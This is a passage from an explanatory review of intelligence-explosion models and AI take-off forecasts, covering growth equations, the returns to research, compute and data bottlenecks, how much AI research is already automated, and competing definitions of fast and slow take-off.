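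Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity in this way. Chan and colleagues say the equation breaks down in the limit, since researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast, and that ε cannot stay positive forever. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend the curve into an S-shape well before the singularity. The equation can still be useful, just as an exponential describes bacteria in a dish well until the food runs out. A hyperbola could be right for only a few years and still describe AI progress well over a huge range of ability, because the curve does most of its rising at the end.

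### The time it takes to go round the loop

Genewein and colleagues write that only hyperbolic growth leads to an actual singularity. This is true for the power-law equation, where A either grows exponentially or more slowly, or reaches infinity in finite time. Ord shows that both statements fail when progress depends on A in other ways. If dA/dt equals A × log A, A eventually outgrows every exponential but is finite at every date. Such an equation might apply if A is the number of AI researchers and each one becomes slightly more productive as that number grows. If dA/dt equals A × (log A)², A reaches infinity in finite time, along a curve that isn't a hyperbola. In general, A reaches infinity in finite time if the time taken by each small gain in A, added up all the way to infinity, has a finite total.

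Kurzweil favoured the A × log A form in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec. He found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

These intermediate cases occupy only a narrow zone as long as the equation treats improvement as continuous. In practice, AI improves in steps, because someone, or some program, has to design each new system, train it and put it to work. Ord calls the time each step takes the *generation time*, a term from the study of populations and epidemics. Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker 30 metres away also gets louder in steps, each about a tenth of a second long, because the sound has to cross the room before the microphone can pick it up again.

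If the generation time has a minimum, there is no singularity, however large the improvements. Only a finite number of trips fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount. Ord proves that growth in steps reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- Ability grows without bound as the number of steps increases.

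A singularity requires both conditions. In Moravec's version of Solomonoff's model, whether the first one holds depends on exactly how quickly the machines speed up. Suppose the first generation takes a year. If the nth generation of machines works n times as fast as the first, the times are 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... years, and their total is infinite. The machines complete 12,366 trips in the first ten years, but they never complete infinitely many. If the nth generation works n² times as fast, the times are 1, 1/4, 1/9, ... years, and infinitely many trips are completed in less than 20 months. In that case, adding the same small improvement on every trip is enough to produce a singularity.

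Some loops take only seconds, as when an AI agent rewrites the software around itself, but Ord expects those gains to run out quickly if the underlying model doesn't change. Better training methods take months to yield a new model, and a new generation of chip-making machines takes decades. He thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could bring the generation time arbitrarily close to zero. He sketches a plausible course in which growth speeds up as machines replace people in the loop, becomes exponential at a much faster rate once the generation time stops falling, and finally levels off. On this view, growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity is the normal case, although the economists' equation had made it look like an unusual exception.

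Li and colleagues reach a similar result with a continuous equation. They assume that a new idea adds to the research workforce only after a fixed delay, as it would if developers had to train a new model first. Any such delay removes the singularity, but growth is still fast. With a three-month delay and values of λ and β that Chan and colleagues take from past AI research, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, a system that had become a thousand times better would be a million times better 6.4 months later, and a trillion times better after another 6.4 months.

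Developers can also move the threshold by diverting effort away from making AI more capable. In Li and colleagues' model, diverting a constant share of the automated workforce delays a singularity but doesn't prevent it. With λ = 1.4, diverting half the workforce multiplies the time to the singularity by about 2.6. Diverting a growing share can prevent a singularity. With the same parameter values, growth becomes only exponential if developers divert 47% of the workforce when A is ten times its starting value and 85% when it is a thousand times. Li and colleagues also construct an example in which diverting a growing share to oversight of AI prevents a singularity, but oversight still falls further and further behind because research on it has poorer returns.

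### An explosion without a fixed date

The growth equation treats progress as continuous and gives a single date for the blow-up. Li and colleagues instead model progress as separate ideas that arrive at random times. Each idea multiplies A by a fixed factor, and the average wait for the next one gets shorter as A grows. They prove that a singularity is certain if ε is positive and impossible otherwise, as in the growth equation, so chance affects only the date.

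Its effect on the date depends on the size of the ideas. Li and colleagues illustrate this with ε = 0.39 and an initial pace equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months, for which the smooth equation gives a singularity after 16.7 months. They stress that these numbers are not forecasts of AI development. The last two columns of the table concern an observer trying to detect the explosion.

| Effect of each idea on A | Mean time to singularity (months) | Range with 90% of outcomes (months) | Ideas needed to detect it | Mean time left at detection (months) |
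|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% gain | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | 130 | 10.1 |
| 10% gain | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 30 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 9 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold gain | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 5 | 0.3 |

The waits between ideas average out when progress comes from hundreds of small ones, but when it comes from a few big breakthroughs, the timing of the singularity depends almost entirely on the wait for the first one or two. Big breakthroughs therefore make both an early and a late singularity more likely. The chance of a singularity within a year is 0.7% if each idea brings a 10% gain, and 20% if each brings a tenfold gain.

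As the singularity approaches, uncertainty about its date shrinks in absolute terms but stays the same as a proportion of the time left, even for someone who knows every number in the model. If each idea doubles A, the remaining time averages 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 90% range from 2.1 to 7.1 times. The singularity is therefore about two to seven months away when doublings take a month, and about two to seven days away when they take a day. A government that needed twelve months to prepare, and wanted to be 95% sure of finishing, would have to start while doublings still took at least 5.6 months. In the illustration they take 4.5 months at the outset, so the government could not be 95% sure of finishing even if it started then.

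Nobody knows ε, and this uncertainty affects the waiting time more than luck does. The wait is inversely proportional to ε, so it could be very long if ε is close to zero. Li and colleagues combined the smooth equation with one published range for the ratio of λ to β, and found a 74% chance that ε is positive. If it is, the median wait is 17 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten. Doubling the period only halves the chance of a longer wait. That chance falls so slowly that the average wait is infinite, even though the singularity is certain to come if ε is positive.

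### Could anyone tell in time?

The observer in the table is idealized. They see each idea as it arrives, and they know the initial rate and exactly how much each idea would speed up research if an explosion were under way. After a set number of ideas, they decide once whether progress is accelerating or is steady and exponential, with at most a 5% chance of error in either case.

The observer has more warning when each idea has a smaller effect. If each idea has an eighth of the effect on the pace of research, the observer needs to see about four times as many. But for the same overall growth, ideas arrive eight times as often, so the observer can decide in roughly half the time. With 1% gains, the observer can decide after about 6.6 months, ten months before the singularity. With tenfold gains, the observer can decide about nine days before it, on average.

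Real observers would do worse because they see ideas only indirectly, through papers, experiments and new models, some of which turn out to be wrong. They also don't know the initial rate or the effect of each idea. They would want to check repeatedly, which would cause more false alarms unless they used a stricter test. But a company's own records contain information that the model leaves out, so the table is best read as a limit on what observers can learn from the timing of ideas alone.

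Li and colleagues' observer has only two possibilities to choose between. Ord's deeper objection to early detection is that without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out a singularity. Suppose that A, some measure of AI, grows at 10% a month, then 20%, then 30%. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten points a month, A follows the curve e^(0.05t²), where t is in months. After two years it is about three trillion times its initial value, but it is finite at every date. Someone who assumed the power-law equation would wrongly conclude from the same early data that a singularity was coming. Whether one is coming depends on what happens to the growth rate at levels of A that nobody has reached.

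He grants that accelerating returns are some evidence for an explosion, and he suggests that governments consider requiring AI companies to report their generation times. Those times bear directly on whether growth can be singular but less on whether it is dangerous, since if AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the growth curve, each year would still bring ten years of progress.

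### Can a singularity be a level?

Chalmers concedes that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithm, on which it fails. A singularity, in which measured intelligence goes to infinity at a finite date, is less sensitive to the choice of measure. Taking the logarithm turns exponential growth into linear growth, but if a measure goes to infinity at some date, its logarithm does so on the same date. The same is true of any rescaling that has no upper limit and keeps systems in the same order. People who disagree about whether AI progress is exponential can therefore still agree about whether it is heading for a singularity.

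The agreement ends when one of the scales has a maximum. Suppose a system fails at 10% of its tasks and its failure rate drops by one percentage point a month. Ord gives the time between failures as an example of a measure that can go to infinity, and here that time can be counted in tasks.

| Months | Success rate | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 95% | 20 |
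| 9 | 99% | 100 |
| 10 | 100% | infinite |

The right-hand column follows a hyperbola with a singularity in the tenth month. The middle column describes the same system and rises steadily to 100%, which is impressive but not mysterious. Ord compares this to Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations for a black hole, which contained a singularity at the event horizon. Physicists eventually established that this singularity came from the choice of coordinates, unlike the one at the centre, which no change of coordinates removes.

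METR's time horizon has no maximum. Ord notes that a system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the sorts of computer task in the test, but might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. The Epoch Capabilities Index has no maximum either, but its formula converts capability into an expected score on each benchmark. An infinite value would mean an expected score of 100% on all of them, and a very good system could in principle answer every question correctly without being infinitely intelligent.

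Every agent scores less than 1 on the Legg-Hutter scale, so scores cannot grow to infinity. A singularity in software efficiency would appear on the scale only as a score approaching some limit, which need not be the maximum or even superhuman. Ord doubts that present methods would succeed at every kind of intellectual work even with unlimited computing power, because training works best where a computer can check the answers. Two AI projects could both go through a singularity in efficiency and end at different scores, while a third could reach the higher score over several centuries without a singularity.

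## What would speed or slow progress from human level to superintelligence?

Progress beyond human level depends on more than the single feedback loop in the growth equation. Developers need ideas, data, chips and electricity. They also have to test their ideas, and governments may stop them. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which can run side by side and speed one another up. They also list seven obstacles and call the size of each an open question. Economists have begun to measure one of these obstacles, the growing difficulty of research. Most of their estimates, which have wide margins of error, lie near the point where AI's contribution to research would just offset that difficulty.

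### Four routes

The simplest route is scaling, which means larger models, more data and more computing power. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, it will be ten billion times as large in a decade. Developers could then run more copies of an AI system for each one running today than there are people. Genewein and colleagues expect the cost of a given AI task to fall about fourfold a year even if spending on hardware stops growing. A task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

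More computing power doesn't automatically bring more intelligence. Brute-force search fails even at chess, because the number of possible games is too large. Chess programs became superhuman largely because their designers found better ways to choose which moves to examine.

New methods could also speed progress. Today's models mostly stop learning once their training ends, and they can process only a limited amount of text at once. Researchers are trying to give them lasting memory, the ability to keep learning during use, and internal models of the world for planning. Genewein and colleagues expect some of these additions to be necessary even for AGI. A more radical change, such as brain-like chips or an entirely different way of training, could bring a large jump in ability, but nobody can forecast such a change because there is no trend to extend.

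Large groups of AI systems could also become superintelligent together, just as a company can do work that none of its employees could do alone. A developer might organise such a group deliberately, or it might grow out of a market in which AI agents buy and sell services. AI groups could avoid some of the inefficiencies of human organisations. A human chief executive can't talk to every employee and so relies on layers of managers, whereas an AI executive could talk to every member of its group. But human teams gain from combining different specialists, while today's AI teams gain mostly from doing many things at once. Nobody knows how much a group of near-identical copies can gain from working together.

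The last route, recursive self-improvement, can take three forms, which Genewein and colleagues compare to the ways humans became more capable:

- **Better designs** resemble genetic evolution. An AI system improves the code, training methods or chips of its successors.
- **Better knowledge** resembles culture. An AI system produces proofs, software or worked answers that later systems can consult or learn from. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess this way, by learning from games against itself while its underlying program stayed the same.
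- **Better cooperation** resembles the division of labour. Specialists save resources, which then support more specialists. Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to grow his own food.

Human genes have changed little in recent millennia, so culture and cooperation account for most of humanity's recent progress. AI systems could improve through culture, cooperation and changes to their underlying design all at once, because developers can redesign an AI in a way that nobody can redesign a person.

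### How human-level systems could be superintelligent together

Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence is outperforming tens of thousands of coordinated experts, which doesn't require any single system to be cleverer than a person. Software can be copied with everything it has learned, so a developer that trained one competent AI researcher would have as many as its computers could run.

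A single company could run the equivalent of millions of expert-level AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, a day. In one test, AI models produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten. This assumes that an expert-level system would need about as much computing power to run as today's systems do.

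Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions or billions of AGIs, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's systems, would fall short of superintelligence. The case is strongest for work that can be split into independent parts, such as checking a large codebase for errors. When each step depends on the one before, extra copies help little, but faster copies still help.

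Having more researchers may also be a poor substitute for having better ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that in the standard economic model, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli considers this implausible. Copies of one model also share its blind spots. If a model misreads a picture in the same way every time, asking a million copies won't produce the right answer.

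### Shortages of data and money

Developers have trained language models largely on text from the internet. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of this text is growing too slowly to support the current pace of progress past 2028. Models can generate more text, but training on it carelessly makes them worse.

The usual answer to a shortage of training data is to have the model make many attempts at a problem, keep the correct ones and train the next model on those. This works well in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the result in seconds, but in biology a check may take a laboratory several weeks. A data shortage might therefore widen the gap between AI's strong and weak subjects. Genewein and colleagues think it could slow AI without being a fundamental barrier.

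Money is a firmer limit on scaling. Investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for a decade. Ten more years at that rate would turn $100 billion a year into about $950 trillion, several times the present annual output of the world economy. Spending growth must therefore slow within the decade unless AI makes the economy grow at an unprecedented rate. Moving data between chips also takes time, and the delay grows as developers connect more of them.

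Cheaper methods would weaken this limit, so the less AI progress depends on scaling, the less a shortage of money matters.

### Thorstad's case against a singularity

David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis*, published in a journal in 2024, is the most systematic philosophical case for expecting such limits to win. His target is the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He gives five reasons for doubt:

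1. The claim requires growth to accelerate for a long time. That is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence.
2. Good ideas become harder to find as a field matures.
3. One component that is hard to improve can hold back the whole system.
4. Physics and the supply of energy limit how far hardware can improve.
5. Huge increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in performance. In chess, exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly steady gains in rating.

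The demand for extraordinary evidence applies most strongly to a literal singularity. Other writers defend weaker claims. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean an acceleration, possibly brief, that compresses years of progress into months or less. Ord expects growth to level off, perhaps after ability has risen by many orders of magnitude. Even if acceleration can't last forever, it may not stop at a harmless point.

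The chess example depends partly on the choice of scale. A gain of 400 rating points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in odds. Thorstad's point still holds if research needs deeper insight, because a system can score higher on one scale without having deeper insight.

The most important evidence for the second reason is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues. They estimated that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking computers from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the same budget would pay for 18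 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months.

This reply covers only the thinking part of research, but experiments also take time and equipment. It also compares a single increase in effort with a continuing need for more. If AI made progress much faster, each further 18-fold increase in effort would be needed much sooner. Whether AI can keep up depends on how quickly research gets harder relative to how quickly AI expands the research workforce.

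### The returns to software research

Economists measure this contest with a ratio called the *returns to research*, or r, which is λ divided by β in the growth equation. It is roughly the number of times a technology doubles for each doubling of total research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if r is above one, because each doubling of effort then more than doubles the AI workforce. Progress slows if r is below one.

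Moore's law shows that research can become much harder without ruling out an intelligence explosion. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubles 20 times in forty years. An 18-fold increase in researchers is a little over four doublings, so each doubling of effort came with nearly five doublings of transistors, which makes r almost 5. For researchers alone, r would be lower, because Bloom and colleagues measured effort by spending, which includes equipment.

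For AI software, the estimates are much lower. Tadepalli compares his own with four others. One is by Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024), on computer chess, and another is by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), on several branches of AI. The other two, both from 2025, are associated with Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson produced one, and Davidson and Houlden produced the other in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

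| Estimate | Type of software | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the efficiency of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
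| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1 to 4 |

Most of the central values are above one, but most of the ranges extend below it. Only Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models has a range entirely above one.

The data are also indirect. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in each field. Computing power was growing rapidly over the same period, so some apparent gains from research may have depended on bigger computers. If so, the true r would be lower than estimated when computing power is fixed. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r.

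Small differences in r matter a lot. Chan and colleagues use the average of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates to calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. This assumes that r stays the same and nothing else slows progress. Davidson and Houlden, who allow for uncertainty in r and for limits on efficiency, give a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one.

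AI could improve chip technology and chip production as well as software. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives a probability of about 50% that better software alone would sustain an acceleration, compared with 65% for better chip technology alone and 80% for producing more chips. The two hardware feedback loops are slower, though, because companies need years to build chip factories.

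*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how these loops reinforce one another. Research in one sector makes other sectors more productive, and the extra output funds more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate don't change the result if the others are automated quickly enough. In principle, this answers Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks, but it doesn't show whether automation will be that quick.

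### Can better ideas replace bigger experiments?

Even a brilliant AI researcher has to test its ideas, and many tests require a lot of computing power. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts this among the strongest objections to the idea that an intelligence explosion could happen without new hardware. If experiments are the bottleneck, millions of extra AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for computing power.

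The speed of progress from human level to superintelligence depends on how easily researchers' thinking can replace computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines this using the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Wages rose relative to the price of computing power during that period. If the companies responded by buying much more computing power per employee, researchers' thinking and computing power are probably substitutes.

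By this test, computing power can easily substitute for employees. When wages rose 1% relative to the price of computing power, computing power per employee rose about 2.6%, and any rise above 1% counts as easy substitution. When substitution is this easy, an intelligence explosion could happen if r is high enough.

But AI models also became much larger, and a useful experiment may need to be nearly as large as the best current model. When Whitfill and Wu counted the number of such experiments instead of computing power, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. More efficient algorithms don't help either, because they make the experiments and the leading models more powerful in the same proportion.

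Both estimates are uncertain. They rest on only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This is close to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

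Developers can already learn a lot from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, a company can run a thousand small tests for the price of one full-size test. A fixed advantage like this would only postpone the bottleneck. To keep avoiding it, AI would have to keep improving at choosing and interpreting small experiments.

AI systems show early signs of the first skill. Chan and colleagues report that these systems can, in some situations, predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will work. They think further research could plausibly also improve predictions of large experiments' results from small ones. But small experiments may be a poor guide to what works at the size of a leading model, and Chan and colleagues say settling the question will take more data.

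### Delays and missing concepts

Some steps take time no matter how much thinking goes into them. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and cells in a laboratory need time to grow. Ord's analysis shows that a minimum delay between generations rules out a singularity but still allows very fast growth. Developers can avoid some delays by improving an existing model instead of retraining it from scratch, and more efficient training shortens the wait for a new one. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much these workarounds can reduce delays.

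A more speculative obstacle is the *abstraction barrier*, proposed by Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors. Current models learn from concepts that people have already put into words, such as force and causation. Lerchner doubts that computation alone can discover entirely new ones. Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on as much text as today's models receive, but with only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus or a theory of gravity.

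No human could have done that either. People took centuries to get from Newton to Einstein, testing and discarding many ideas, so it is fairer to compare them with a community of AI systems that can run experiments. Genewein and colleagues accept that such a community might go far beyond human level even if each member remained near it. But if new concepts have to be tested against the physical world, the pace of experiments would limit AI's progress, rather than the speed of computers.

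### Deliberate slowdown

Governments and companies could also choose to slow down. Serious accidents, misuse or mass unemployment might persuade voters to demand a slowdown. Governments could require approval before a company trains or uses a powerful model, or limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period. Genewein and colleagues think such a reaction could block further scaling even if it remained technically possible and affordable.

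Competition discourages a deliberate slowdown. A country that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals, and companies may move their research to places with weaker rules. States that adopt powerful technologies have also tended to outlast those that resist them. Unlike the other obstacles, a deliberate slowdown depends on decisions that nobody has made yet, so data on AI research can't show how large it will be.

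### How much AI research does AI already do?

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues put the figure for March at 1%. To produce the estimate, Anthropic divided the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by the staff time spent on each, and had its own models rate how far Claude had taken over each one. As Tadepalli notes, the company published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the individual ratings.

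How much of AI research is automated depends heavily on what one counts. By May, AI systems were already writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic approved. Writing code is only part of research, and someone still has to decide what to build and judge whether it works.

OpenAI has described its own use of AI more generally. In a statement that Chan and colleagues quote, it says that nearly all its teams, technical or not, use AI assistance, and that agents that run code help train, evaluate and secure future models.

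Wide use of AI doesn't show how much of the work it can finish alone. According to Chan and colleagues, the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days, while the best systems in 2023 could complete only tasks that take seconds. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

### Why finished tasks don't mean equally fast progress

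When only part of a project gets faster, the remaining parts limit how much faster the whole can go. If the 26% of work led by Claude took no human time and researchers still had to do everything else, they would finish in 74% of the time, so research would be about 1.35 times as fast. With 90% of the work automated, it would be ten times as fast.

Research is somewhat more flexible than that, because doing more of one task can partly make up for doing less of another. With the flexibility Tadepalli assumes, the upper limit for 26% automation rises from 1.35 to about 2.2, though reaching it would require unlimited AI labour.

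Some tasks that AI completes add nothing to progress. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study that found software maintainers would reject many AI-written changes that had passed a popular coding benchmark. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that better performance on general tasks may not help with the activities that limit AI research, and that more research output may not lead to better systems.

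Tadepalli distinguishes progress in *capability*, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, from progress in *efficiency*, how much of that work it does with a given amount of computing power. An intelligence explosion without new hardware or extra staff needs both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck on the tasks that AI can't do. If only capability improves, the same AI workforce has to cover more and more tasks.

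Capability seems to be improving fast enough. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and task lengths to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. Efficiency is closer to the borderline. It has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while staff numbers at leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold, which gives the r of 1.07 in the table.

To allow for errors in these figures, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible values. Both kinds of progress were fast enough for an explosion in 49% of them. In another 37%, only efficiency progress was too slow. He warns that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are noisy and based on past data. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, and it assumes that longer tasks are always harder for AI, which METR's data only partly support. The more useful result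 is that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing everything else in the model.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From companies' reports of how much AI helps their engineers, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% a point since coding agents appeared. The best models gain 14 points in a year, which would make research 3.3 times as productive at 9% a point and seven times as productive at 15%.

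The two papers are compatible because feedback that is too weak today could pass the threshold as AI takes over more research. Cunningham and colleagues report ample evidence that the gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

They also point out that such an acceleration could be narrow. AI might rapidly get better at improving algorithms and scoring well on AI research benchmarks without improving nearly as much at other work. In that case, even a feedback loop at full strength would not produce superintelligence, which requires superhuman ability at virtually all cognitive tasks.

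## How do forecasters define a fast or a slow take-off?

Forecasters have never agreed on what makes the take-off from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence fast or slow. Some measure the time between two milestones, some measure how quickly the world economy doubles, and some compare a year's research progress with that of a normal year in the past. Others use "slow" to mean smooth. Most of these measures require choosing a start and an end, so two people who expect the same events can disagree about whether the take-off will be fast.

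### Days, years or centuries

In his 2014 book, Bostrom sorted take-offs by the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. According to AI Impacts, he defined a slow take-off as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* explains that Bostrom thought a slow take-off should be reasonably safe because humanity would have time to coordinate and to work out how to give AI the right goals. In a fast one, people could do little except rely on preparations they had already made.

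Bostrom's bands leave gaps, so a take-off of three weeks is neither fast nor moderate. The LessWrong wiki entry *AI takeoff* uses "hard takeoff" for anything from minutes to months, so a three-month take-off is hard by that definition but moderate by Bostrom's.

The end of the scale is also further away than the word "superintelligence" suggests. *Superintelligence 6* (Grace, 2014), a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, describes his curve, which passes human level, then the point where one system matches all of human civilisation, and ends at "strong superintelligence". Someone who measured the same curve only up to Genewein and colleagues' standard, tens of thousands of coordinated experts, would get a shorter take-off.

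The length of a take-off also depends on which system counts as its start. Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls both "AGI" and "superintelligence" very slippery terms. She thinks that people who expect AGI within a year or two are especially likely to mean a mild version of it. Their take-offs look longer because they are measured from a weaker system.

### Effort and resistance

Bostrom also proposed a ratio to explain what sets the speed:

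rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

*Optimisation power* is the effort that people and machines put into improving a system. *Recalcitrance* is how much effort each improvement takes. If optimisation power doubles while recalcitrance halves, intelligence rises four times as fast.

Bostrom expected effort to grow once AI reached human level, at first because success would attract investors. Later the system would reach what he called the *crossover*, after which its own work would drive most of its improvement. He also thought recalcitrance might be low at that stage, because a new system could read the whole internet, its developers could buy more computers, or a single missing insight might complete an otherwise finished design. He concluded that a fast or moderate take-off was likely, though he didn't exclude a slow one.

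*Superintelligence 6* contains several objections to the case for a fast take-off. A system would probably have read most of the internet on its way to human level, and its developers would already have bought the hardware if it was cheap and useful. The first point has held for language models. The crossover may also be a long way off. If Google's employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, making the search engine 10% faster saves the company 0.05% of its time, which hardly speeds up the next improvement. A project needs to supply a large share of its own inputs before the feedback matters, and more investment doesn't guarantee that.

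The ratio holds by definition, so it can't show which of these people is right. It also depends on the unit used to measure intelligence. If a team of fixed size doubles its systems' score every year, recalcitrance halves each year when intelligence is measured by the score, but stays constant when intelligence is measured by the number of doublings.

### One system or a whole economy

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about take-off on the blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is a nickname for a sudden, local take-off, in which a single AI becomes far more capable than the rest of the world.

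Yudkowsky argued that the processes behind past improvements have themselves stayed almost the same. Natural selection produced cats, which don't improve natural selection, and human brains produced science, but scientists have the same brain structure as the first farmers. There are rare exceptions, such as the evolution of sex, which made evolution itself work better. An AI that could redesign itself completely would also improve the process doing the improving. Yudkowsky expected this feedback to fizzle out below some threshold and explode above it, with little in between.

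Hanson replied by imagining a company, UberTool, whose tools help its staff make better tools. It tells investors that it will keep the improvements secret until it can dominate most industries. He thought few people would believe the plan, and that the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In the 1960s, Engelbart's team built hypertext, the mouse and video conferencing, partly so that these tools would help them develop better ones. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the feedback loop had been too weak, because too little of the team's output went back into making the team itself more capable.

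Hanson and Yudkowsky also listed conditions under which one competitor pulls far ahead of the others. A leader gains most when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when earlier wins make later ones easier. Rivals stay close when they can copy one another, share standards or depend on one another's products.

Hanson's reading of economic history led him to think the next era might bring an economy that doubles every month or even faster, though his position is sometimes called "slow". Monthly doubling would multiply the economy about 4,000-fold in a year. The two men mainly disagreed about whether the growth would happen in one machine or across an economy of competing machines.

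*Foom & Doom 1* describes a later version of the local scenario, in which a small team with very little computing power goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in days, weeks or perhaps months. AI has so far developed more as Hanson expected. The leading models need enormous data centres, and in November 2026 two rival companies reached almost the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index within about a week of each other. But people still direct most AI research, so nobody has yet seen Yudkowsky's loop operate at full strength.

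### How wide is the human range?

Yudkowsky also argued that people misjudge distances on the scale. He thought the gap between a dull person and Einstein was small on a scale that also includes other animals and possible machines, and that it looks enormous to people because they mostly compare themselves with one another. Bostrom followed him, suggesting that this gap is probably smaller than the one between Einstein and a superintelligence.

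If the gap in intelligence between a dull person and Einstein is small, a take-off could look sudden even if AI improved at a steady pace. Suppose AI gains ten points a year on some scale of intelligence. It would go from the dull person's level to Einstein's in about ten weeks if they are two points apart, but would take three years if they are 30 points apart.

Chess is a counterexample, at least within one game. Programs were beating amateurs in tournaments by 1967, but none beat the world champion in a match until 1997. The general claim is harder to test because it concerns the distances between minds, and a ranking shows only their order.

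### Doublings of world output

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on economic output. A take-off is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. It is fast if the first one-year doubling happens without an earlier four-year doubling. If output never doubles within a year, one could say there has been no take-off.

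The test uses output, which economists already measure, and doesn't require a definition of human-level AI or superintelligence. It also captures Christiano's concern with whether weaker AI would transform the world before very powerful AI arrived. Doubling in four years requires average growth of 19% a year, far beyond anything the world economy has achieved. In a slow take-off, people would therefore go through several years of upheaval before facing the most powerful systems, whereas in a fast one those systems might arrive in a fairly ordinary world.

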